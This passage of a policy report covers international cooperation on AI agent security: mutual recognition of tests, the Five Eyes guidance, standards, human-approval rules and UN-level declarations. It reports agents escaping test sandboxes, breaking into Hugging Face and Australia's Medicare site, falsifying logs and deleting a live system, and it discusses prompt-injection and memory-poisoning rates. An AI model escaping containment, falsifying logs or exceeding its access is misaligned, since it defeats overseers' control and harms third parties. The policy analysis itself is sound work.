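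Pairs of countries have been moving faster than the Network. South Korea and Canada agreed in July to support interoperable standards for evaluating frontier models, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Britain and Australia plan to develop best practice for joint testing, as ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported. The agreement that Britain and Canada renewed in October comes closest to mutual recognition. It includes work on standards "to enable recognition" of security practices, but the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) doesn't commit either country to accepting the other's test results.

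### What mutual recognition needs

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results or certificates as if they were its own. The developer pays for one test instead of a separate test in each country, and a country without a laboratory can rely on another country's.

The closest precedent is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed the first recognition arrangement in 1998, and more than 30 countries now take part, though China and Russia do not. A product's maker specifies the product and the threats it should resist. A licensed laboratory studies the design and attacks the product. A national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept.

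| Requirement | Common Criteria | AI agents in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent tests | A shared standard and method, with jointly written requirements for some types of product | Some shared scenarios, but scores for the same model can differ by more than 20 points |
| Accredited testers | Licensed laboratories; members check one another's national agencies | No common accreditation for testing agents |
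| Access | The maker supplies the product and design documents, and sometimes the source code | Often only an online connection to the model |
| Retesting after updates | A certificate covers one version; small changes need a review and large ones a new evaluation | No agreed rule |
| Disputes | Members negotiate, then turn to a joint committee | No procedure |

Equivalent tests require common terms as well as common tasks. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, standards bodies use vocabularies for risks and controls that only partly overlap, which makes results hard to compare across borders. Even within the third exercise, "safe" sometimes meant that the agent had refused and sometimes that it had completed the task properly.

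Accreditation means that an official body confirms a laboratory's competence. Japan has brought its accreditation bodies together to design a system for AI that other countries could recognize, according to Japan AISI's *Activity Report (Summary)* (2026). The plan is at an early stage, and its first case study was on teams of people and machines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so accreditation for testing agents should also cover containment. A laboratory should have to show that it can keep an agent off the internet before it tests the agent's hacking skills.

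Testers also have to be independent. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed a letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on what they find. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also recommends that developers use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Under the Common Criteria, product makers also pay the laboratories that test their products, but a national agency reviews the laboratories' work before a product gets a certificate.

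Laboratories have a harder time getting access to agents than to firewalls. A laboratory can buy a firewall and keep it, but an agent's model may exist only on its developer's computers. The developer can change the model, limit the tests or hide the model's reasoning, which helped testers spot unsafe plans in the third exercise. Governments can also block access. When the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, no foreign laboratory could have retested them. A recognition agreement would need to guarantee accredited laboratories access to a model for the life of its certificate.

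Countries could settle disputes about results the way the three institutes resolved mismatched math scores in the 2024 exercise, by exchanging code and logs, finding the cause and running the test again. If they still disagreed, a third laboratory could decide. While a dispute is open, a member should be able to suspend recognition of a certificate if it has evidence of danger.

The record of the Common Criteria is also a reason to keep expectations modest. In 2014 its members narrowed automatic recognition largely to basic evaluations and products tested against jointly written requirements. Deeper evaluations were slow, expensive and hard to compare. A group of European countries continued to recognize one another's more demanding certificates, which suggests that a few governments with similar laboratories can accept more of each other's results than a large group can.

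A certificate also does not guarantee that a product is secure. In 2017, researchers found that widely used chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, although Germany's cybersecurity agency had certified the chips. Estonia had about 750,000 identity cards with such chips and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates until cardholders could update them.

### Can an agent that keeps changing hold a certificate?

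A chip stays more or less the same for years, but an agent's model, tools and memory can all change within weeks, so a certificate for an agent might be out of date soon after it is issued.

The objection is strong against a five-year certificate for a whole agent, but weaker against a short-term certificate that lapses after specified changes. A new model would require a full retest, a new tool would require only the tests in which an attacker could exploit that tool, and a cosmetic change would require none. Retesting doesn't have to take long, because most of it is automatic. The Korean and Singaporean institutes each ran 330 tests and had people check about 33 of them, which a large developer could manage after every major update. Urgent security fixes should go out first and be tested afterward.

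The travel agency has less control because it rents its model from a developer, which might alter the model without changing its name. Nobody at the agency would then know that the certificate had lapsed. Developers would have to offer fixed versions or tell customers about each change. Some already offer dated versions, but they eventually retire them.

Critics can reply that frequent testing only produces more unreliable numbers. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. If the booking agent gave in to a quarter of injected instructions, it would still resist all of them in about one in 18 ten-run tests, since 0.75 to the tenth power is 0.056. Testers would need around 300 runs without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1 percent.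 Even at 1 percent, an attacker who could send 100 emails would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These calculations also assume that real attacks resemble those in the test, but attackers will look for attacks that differ from them.

This is a good argument against certifying that an agent "resists prompt injection", but not against certifying the controls around it. The travel agency's server blocks payments to any account except the hotel group's registered one. It is ordinary software that applies the same rule whichever model makes the request, and a laboratory can examine it much as it would a firewall. A certificate for the server could remain valid for years, even if the model changed. The server would not stop the agent from booking the wrong week, however, so the hotel group would still want recent test results for the model's behavior and would have to treat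 them as evidence rather than a guarantee.

Mutual recognition also makes it harder to keep tests secret. Countries can't easily judge whether two tests are equivalent without seeing them, but developers can train models on any test that becomes public. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the American center, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Accredited laboratories could share a private pool of tasks, draw a different sample for each evaluation and replace the tasks regularly. The pool would probably be limited to close allies because it would contain working attacks and could leak.

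If every member had to accept every certificate, developers might also choose the most lenient laboratory, and the 22-point gap between Singapore and South Korea on Model A shows how much they could gain. Other industries deal with this through proficiency testing, in which laboratories examine identical samples and any whose results differ from the rest have to find out why. The Network's exercises already come close to this. In the next one, the Network could give every institute the same few agents, set in advance how far apart the scores may be, and publish which institutes stayed within the limit. Only those institutes' results would qualify for recognition.

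Until then, governments could accept each other's test evidence but decide for themselves whether an agent passes. For example, Japan could accept a Brazilian laboratory's logs as genuine, apply its own pass mark and run any missing tests, such as attacks written in Japanese. This would save less money than full recognition, because someone in Japan would still have to read the logs. But it would work even where national laws set different requirements, and Japan would learn fairly quickly which foreign laboratories it could also trust to decide whether an agent passes.

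## Common security standards and the obstacles to them

Japan could apply its own pass mark to a Brazilian test of the booking agent, but it would first have to decide what a secure agent must do. If every country decided this separately, the travel agency would face a different list of security measures in each market. Governments and standards bodies already recommend much the same measures for agents. They differ far more over who must adopt them, by when, and what happens to a company that doesn't.

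Suppose a government wants a person to approve large payments before an agent makes them. It can publish guidance recommending this, which companies are free to ignore. It can support a technical standard that defines a large payment and specifies how the approval must work, so that a laboratory can check it. Standards are usually voluntary too. The government can also pass a law with a deadline and a penalty.

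In practice, laws, standards and guidance overlap. EU laws often set a general goal and leave the details to European standards, and regulators presume that a company following those standards complies with the law. Guidance can become binding on suppliers when a government writes it into their contracts. Faveri and colleagues cite collections of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American laws and regulations, and they find that companies are often unsure which ones to follow.

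### The Five Eyes guidance

Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share intelligence in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. On May 1, 2026, six of their cyber agencies (two of them American) released Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It was the alliance's first guidance specifically on agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

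| Risk | One of the agencies' examples | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments with the agent's broad permissions | Minimum permissions, short-lived credentials, a registry of approved agents |
| Design and configuration | A customer-service agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up, which lets an attacker reach the billing system | A permission check for every request, separate network zones |
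| Behavior | An agent with the task of maximizing uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Adversarial testing, explicit prohibitions, human approval |
| Structural | One agent picks a malicious tool and spreads its false results to other agents that trust it | Isolation, a list of approved tools, limits on resources |
| Accountability | Several agents share a task, and nobody can tell which one caused a wrong payment | Unified logs that agents can't alter, named people who answer for errors |

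The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to increase the agents' autonomy in stages. CISA (2026) acknowledged that organizations increasingly use agents in mission-critical environments, which means many have already gone beyond this advice.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could decide for itself might exempt the action that matters most. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

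Some of this applies directly to the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test environment and falsified logs. But an approval step only stops agents that can't get around it. The agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) but don't specify how strong the isolation has to be. A technical standard would supply that kind of detail. The agencies also admit that the relevant standards are immature.

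The guidance is not binding, although that could change for companies that sell to the US government. Crowell & Moring thinks it may influence the mandatory security requirements that the Defense Department plans for the AI it buys. A proposed clause for other federal contracts would require suppliers to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. That would help investigators only if the supplier noticed the incident before deleting the logs.

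### What the standards bodies offer for agents

The G7's Hiroshima process began in 2023 with principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code calls for developers to test their models, invest in security and share information about incidents. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish their answers to a common OECD questionnaire about these practices, and about 20 did so in the first round. The 2023 code mentions tool use as a risk to assess but has no detailed rules on an agent's credentials or memory. The G7 took up agents in 2026. The process still depends on companies to describe their own practices and has no inspectors or fines.

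ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for most industries, have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. An auditor can certify the travel agency under this standard without testing how its booking agent withstands attacks. The committee's vocabulary standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve goals, which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner.

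EN 304 223, a more concrete text from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It builds on a British code of practice from January 2025. The requirements cover AI in general, but one is well suited to agents. It limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and requires somebody to assess the risk of granting them. This is much easier to check than a general recommendation to be careful. The Five Eyes agencies list the ETSI standard among their references.

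Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. The standards cover the systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Most agents probably fall outside that group, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. The Act's list of attacks that high-risk systems must resist includes data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection, according to *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026). The standards could add it, since the Act's wording doesn't limit them to the attacks it names.

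*AI Identity* (2026) notes that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative in the United States has three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In 2025 NIST also proposed adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The adapted controls could be very useful because American agencies and many companies already use the catalog.

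Government bodies don't always keep track of each other's work. In a report updated on July 6, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found no US government guidance specifically on agents, according to Forkast. CISA and the NSA had co-written such guidance two months earlier.

Nearly all of these texts explain how a company should secure its own agents. They offer the Japanese hotel group much less help with an agent from a company it has never heard of. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that the frameworks from NIST, Singapore and the EU are broadly adequate inside one firm but not for agents that interact on the open internet. Ruan works for a blockchain foundation and favors blockchain-based remedies, but Reid and colleagues draw much the same distinction.

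### Human approval in four jurisdictions

Human control of AI is one example of how much legal requirements vary between governments. The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and each government below has a rule or recommendation on human control.

| Jurisdiction | What it asks for | Who must do it | From when | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | People can oversee, override and stop the system | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, for listed uses; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
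| United States (federal) | Human oversight of "high-impact" AI | Federal agencies | April 2026 | No fine, but the agency has to stop using the system |
| China | A way to shut the agent down; filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | Operators of agents, with the strictest duties in fields such as health care and finance | Policy issued May 8, 2026; detailed standards to follow | None specific to agents yet |
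| Singapore | Human approval at defined checkpoints | Nobody; a recommendation to any organization that uses agents | January 2026 | None |

The EU has the highest fines and one of the latest start dates. Its 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Even when they apply, Article 14 of the AI Act will require only that a supervisor can disregard or override what the system does, and generally won't require anyone to approve an action in advance. Italy has gone further, with prison sentences of up to five years for failing to ensure that an AI system is safe and under human oversight, or up to eight years if national security is at risk, according to *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026) from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ.

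No American federal law requires private companies to have a person approve what their agents do. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires human oversight only when federal agencies use AI for important decisions. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on independent checks of their most powerful models. According to Letem světem Applem's *Donald Trump podepsal dohodu o regulaci AI* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls should follow by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in December. These standards could include human approval, but the accord would still be voluntary.

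Tam's *United States* summarizes the binding laws in some US states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws concern how developers manage severe risks, and a developer could comply without requiring a person to approve an agent's payments.

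China's internet regulator and two economic ministries issued the country's policy on agents. It defines agents, announces a filing system for sensitive sectors and commissions standards on agent identity and communication between agents, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). Forkast lists the sensitive sectors as health care, finance, transportation, judicial services and public security, while companies elsewhere mostly assess themselves. AlgeriaTech reports that operators must also keep a kill switch, but that much of the enforcement process is still unwritten. Approval can prevent problems before a kill switch is needed.

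Singapore asks for the most specific form of approval but has the weakest means of enforcing it. Inside Privacy describes its framework for agents as non-binding. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the framework calls for approval checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior by the agent, and limits the user has set. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that the framework keeps people accountable for an agent's risks and doesn't treat the agent as a legal person.

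Under Singapore's framework, the finance manager should approve the travel agency's ¥900,000 deposit because it is non-refundable. The EU's rule would not apply because booking hotels is not a high-risk use. The American rule would not apply either. In China, the agency would probably only have to assess itself. None of the four would have legally required OpenAI to have a person approve the commands the agent ran after entering Australia's Medicare site during a test.

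A common standard for when AI agents need human approval looks achievable. The Five Eyes agencies and Singapore both single out actions that are hard to reverse, and a Chinese-led World Internet Conference study from November 2026 recommends human confirmation for "high-impact operations". Officials in Singapore and China have also noted that attackers can exploit a human supervisor's limited attention, so the standard should require approval for only a short list of actions.

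### Two wider comparisons

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. The conference is an organization based in China. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance did most of the writing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the project.

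For each country, the researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts, such as whether the government has published a document on agents or held an emergency exercise involving AI. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S (the best) to D on each indicator. The tier depends on whether a country meets key conditions rather than on a points total. The researchers describe countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

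| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Agent permissions, responsibility and traceability | About 8 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controls on risky deployments | 5 |

The countries are thus much better at writing standards and attending meetings than at warning each other, which fits the Medicare case.

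The study's numbers need careful interpretation, though. A country can reach tier A for standards by adopting an international AI standard word for word, joining the ISO/IEC committee and publishing a work plan, none of which makes any agent more secure. The study may also understate readiness to report incidents, because it counts general cybersecurity laws only if they explicitly mention AI. It counts EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy. When the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded it as missing, so a government that works in secret looks unprepared. The published criteria do let others check the results.

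The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* covers only the EU, the United States and China, from 2025 to early 2026. It compares their regulatory philosophies, institutions and priorities qualitatively and does not score them. It concludes that all three want to balance innovation against risk but have taken different paths, which reflect differences in their politics and in what their societies expect. The EU's supranational structure allows common rules for all members. In the United States, conflict between the states and the federal government is growing. China makes rules step by step as the technology changes.

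This comparison explains well why the three won't adopt one general AI law. It is less useful for agent security, where the recommended measures are similar, and parts of it are out of date. Since early 2026, the EU has delayed some of its main duties, the White House has signed an accord with developers, and China has issued a policy specifically on agents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is more current, comparing the policies of eight jurisdictions as of August 15. But the eight were selected for their variety, so they can't show how common any approach is worldwide.

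### Obstacles that technical work could remove

Governments define agents differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys official definitions and identifies four recurring mistakes: describing agents as if they were people, confusing different technical designs, treating autonomy as a series of levels, and misunderstanding how agents learn and remember. British regulators, for example, use a scale of five levels of autonomy, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). China's definition includes memory, so if the travel agency turned off its agent's memory to prevent poisoning, a lawyer might argue that the agent no longer met the definition, although it could still spend the agency's money.

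Disputes like this will probably be rare, because most commercial agents meet every definition. The Five Eyes agencies and the World Internet Conference, for example, describe agents in very similar terms. A standards committee could avoid the remaining disputes by basing each requirement on what the software can do. A rule that a person must approve irreversible payments makes sense for any program that can make them. The International Center for Law & Economics has proposed a common vocabulary and standard fields for incident reports, partly because this would cut costs for companies that report under several laws.

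It is hard to write standards as quickly as companies release products. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The EU gave the delay as one of its main reasons for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. By contrast, OpenClaw, the assistant in the gym case, came out in late 2025 and had more than two million monthly users by March 2026, according to Ruan.

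Gaps in research also hold back common standards, because a committee can't standardize a defense that doesn't exist yet. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long an attack takes to have an effect. Of the 28 resulting combinations, seven had no published defense, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. No test set in the survey covered attacks that build up over several sessions, such as memory poisoning, even though one such technique got its false memories stored in 98 percent of attempts. The exact counts are uncertain because Chu did all the sorting alone and left out most unpublished industry work.

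However, many of the measures that limit the damage are old. Computer scientists have recommended giving programs the fewest possible permissions since the 1970s, and the format for passing authority between agents in the hotel example dates from 2020. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that an agent's risks often appear when someone gives it new capabilities or uses it in a new setting. Requirements for permissions, approvals and logs can address those risks better than requirements for a particular model. It would make sense to put these stable requirements in the standard itself and the tests for specific attacks in an annex that a smaller group could update every few months.

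### Obstacles that need a political decision

Even with identical standards, a company could pay millions for a violation in one country and nothing in another. Gardhouse and Oueslati recount that in December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage in part of the company's cloud. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls. An approval step for deleting live systems might have prevented the outage whether the agent or the access controls were at fault. Singapore's framework would recommend such a step, but no authority there could fine a company for leaving it out. In the EU, a programming tool like this would normally fall outside the rules for high-risk systems.

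*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU treats AI as a product and often requires checks before it goes on sale, while the United States mostly acts against harmful conduct afterward. Both are also divided internally. Mondaq's *The Rules Of Artificial Intelligence* describes the growing differences between American state laws and notes that Italy splits supervision among two national AI authorities and three financial regulators.

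Differences in a standard's legal force between countries matter less for large companies than for small ones. A developer that sells in Europe may find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest rules. Even a voluntary industry standard can be expensive to ignore in the United States, because courts can treat it as evidence of reasonable care. But a small company that sells only at home has little reason to comply with foreign law. Only legislatures can change that, although a technical committee can draft a text for them to adopt.

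Secrecy makes it hard to trust a standard. A day after the White House ceremony, the government still hadn't published the accord the companies had signed, Letem světem Applem reported. Australia hasn't published its review of the Medicare case either. Some secrecy is justified, as with tests of hacking ability, but the Five Eyes guidance shows that even intelligence agencies can publish useful advice without revealing much.

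Secrecy can cause distrust that lasts for years. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that the NSA had helped design. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built in a weakness it could exploit, and NIST withdrew the method the next year. In 2018 ISO members declined to adopt two NSA encryption methods, partly because experts from allied countries suspected another hidden weakness. Some governments may hesitate to copy the Five Eyes guidance because the NSA co-wrote it. Open drafts and public testing can help by letting outsiders look for hidden weaknesses, but they can't make a government reveal which flaws it is keeping for its spies to use.

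Rivalry between the United States and China has blocked a common security standard before. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security method, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with Chinese companies to get the encryption details. The United States objected, and China shelved the requirement in 2004. In 2006 ISO's members rejected WAPI in favor of the method that most Wi-Fi devices already used.

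Each country wants to lead in AI. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes that the United States attracted nearly $110 billion in private AI investment in 2024, more than five times as much as Europe, and credits light US regulation with helping American companies. Forkast describes the American, European and Chinese approaches as three incompatible frameworks. *AI Identity* argues that harmonization can't resolve the differences, because governments disagree about what problem the rules should solve. It gives the example of an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules but might break China's rules on labeling AI content.

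This argument is strong for content, where governments have different political aims, but weaker for security. China and the United States both want to stop strangers from hijacking agents on their networks. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) finds that the EU, American and Chinese frameworks follow incompatible logics but are converging on safety and transparency. China and the United States also both belong to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where they could probably agree on how an agent should store its keys, as long as neither had to accept the other's inspectors or certificates. Leaders would accept those only if they decided that the security benefit outweighed the loss of control.

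Companies can profit from incompatible rules and systems. An online store that accepts only its own shopping agent keeps its customers from comparing prices elsewhere. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, and accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a person. Amazon had a real security concern, since it couldn't tell who was logging in, but it also sells its own shopping assistant. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes a draft law by Senator Mark Warner that would require platforms with at least 50 million American users to provide an interface for independent agents. The agents would need a user's express permission, which the user could withdraw.

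Governments sometimes share these interests. The University of Turku comparison finds that lobbying by technology companies has long held back US federal regulation, and that Chinese authorities have acted against counterfeit AI services in ways that protect leading companies such as DeepSeek.

Companies lose money when their products can't work together. Google launched a protocol for communication between agents in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, some of them competitors. A developer may therefore support a common format for connecting agents but oppose a rule requiring it to open its own store to them. Engineers can write the interface, but lawmakers or competition authorities have to decide whether a dominant company must offer it.

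Poorer countries often lack the staff to apply any of these standards. In the World Internet Conference study, high-income countries were clearly better prepared than the rest, and the poorest group was particularly weak in technical testing and in assigning responsibility. That group had only three members, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which is too few for firm conclusions. Income also doesn't explain everything, since countries with similar overall readiness had different strengths. *Regulating AI Agents* lists limited institutional capacity among the main weaknesses even in the EU's supervision of agents.

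The gap matters to richer countries too, because an attacker can use a badly secured agent anywhere. Ruan cites a security company that found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet in 82 countries. Some help would cost very little. ETSI's standards are free, but ISO charges for most of its own, so governments could pay ISO to make its AI security standards free. They could also translate the tests and share the software that runs them. A regulator in Ethiopia would then have the same checklist as one in Germany, but it would still need engineers who could use it and a budget to pay them enough to stay.

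## Declarations, a treaty or a new institution

Each form of agreement involves a trade-off between membership, legal force, speed and the means of checking compliance. Ethiopia, for example, has the same vote as the United States in the UN General Assembly, so it would help write any UN agreement on agents. It would have much less influence over a standards body founded by a few rich countries, but that body could probably start work years earlier.

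| Form | Who joins | Legal force | How quickly it can work | Who checks compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration | Any leaders or companies willing to sign | None | Weeks or months | Usually nobody |
| Framework convention | Ideally every country | Binding on countries that ratify it, but vague until protocols add details | Climate talks opened in 1991; the first binding emissions targets took effect in 2005 | Members report on themselves and experts review the reports |
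| Inspection agency | Countries that agree to inspections | Binding | President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953; it opened in 1957 | The agency's own inspectors |
| Standards body without a treaty | A core group at first, then others under pressure | None until members put the standards into national law | The G7 founded a body against money laundering in July 1989; it issued standards in April 1990 | Members assess one another's laws and regulators |

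By early December 2026, governments had signed several declarations on advanced AI. The other forms were still proposals.

### The Call for Control

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters in New York. Støre recruited some of the other leaders by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*.

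Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish president's office also gave 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), but the 22 signatures led some outlets to report 22 countries, as in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. Twelve of the 20 countries are in Europe, including Germany, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

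 (Türkiye lies partly in Europe and counts in both groups.)

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. Nor did Italy, Poland, Japan, South Korea or India. More than 30 countries had joined by October 28, according to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate*.

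*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is about a page long and never uses the word "agent". But the leaders clearly had agents in mind, because they refer to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

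Mandatory testing before deployment would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Medicare site. Both happened before deployment, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from this kind of test. More testing without better containment could lead to more escapes. The clause on sharing incident reports is more useful for agent security, but it doesn't set a deadline or mention telling the victim.

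Some coverage overstated the Call. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* said it called for binding international oversight, but the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" an institution. They also did not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting.

Stubb and Støre held an online follow-up meeting on October 28. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, although other reports counted 22 countries and the Commission. Besides Singapore's reporting pilot, they discussed how all countries could come to trust the most advanced models, and what principles every state could accept and developers could apply. Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, asked for access to defensive tools and expertise because her country was under a large cyberattack that AI had probably made easier. The meeting produced no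 new public commitments, but experts from interested countries are to study possible international mechanisms.

### The Paris Call and other coalitions

On November 9, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held an online meeting that led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit. The Next Web also reported ten companies, but Libnanews (2026) counted seven. The governments of the United States and China, Google and Meta did not sign.

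OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures matter because both companies' agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The companies agreed to disclose known risks, allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious problems and have ways to shut their models down. Evaluations are supposed to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results. If the evaluations included ordinary tasks, they could also reveal unprompted intrusions, which the institutes did not look for in their joint tests.

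A shutdown mechanism is only useful if somebody decides to use it, and on June 27 OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and let the test continue. The commitment would be stronger if it named the events that require a shutdown, such as an agent reaching the internet from an isolated test. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, and The Next Web reported that the companies promised outside testing only "where appropriate".

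More governments attended than signed. cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* lists US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan among the participants. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which could bring the subject before the United States and China together.

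The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They want to protect the technology and infrastructure that AI depends on, including energy, transportation and digital networks, and to reduce dependence on suppliers they don't trust, Anews reported. These measures would do little for a hospital whose network an agent had entered. But the members agreed to set up working groups, including one on security, where Australia or Singapore, which had both signed the Call for Control, could raise incidents involving agents.

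Two governments can cooperate even less formally. Britain and Norway signed a statement on November 12 under which their AI bodies will share good practice on security and testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also means neither country has a legal claim if the other does nothing.

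### What the UN can decide

The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither can make rules. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence. They can tell governments how often agents escape from tests, for example, but their mandate does not allow them to prescribe policy. On September 21 the panel published a brief on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). It called for new safeguards because the current ones were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

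The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all 193 UN member states discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Participants can compare policies and look for common ground, but they don't negotiate binding texts.

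Some ideas raised at UN meetings are specific enough to be useful for agents. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker asked for verifiable agent identity, traceable delegation and effective revocation, with an Estonian project as an example. The hotel group would need much the same things to accept a booking from a Brazilian agent. A forum like the Dialogue could help build support for them, but the standards bodies would still have to write the specifications.

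The General Assembly, which is due to hold a meeting on AI on December 15, 2026, has more power than either body. It could create a new UN organ, ask the scientific panel to study agents or begin negotiations on a treaty. But it can't order a company to isolate its tests or a government to hand over logs, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind all member states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

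Negotiations would not produce a treaty quickly. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2019 to draft a cybercrime convention and adopted the text in December 2024, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

### A framework convention

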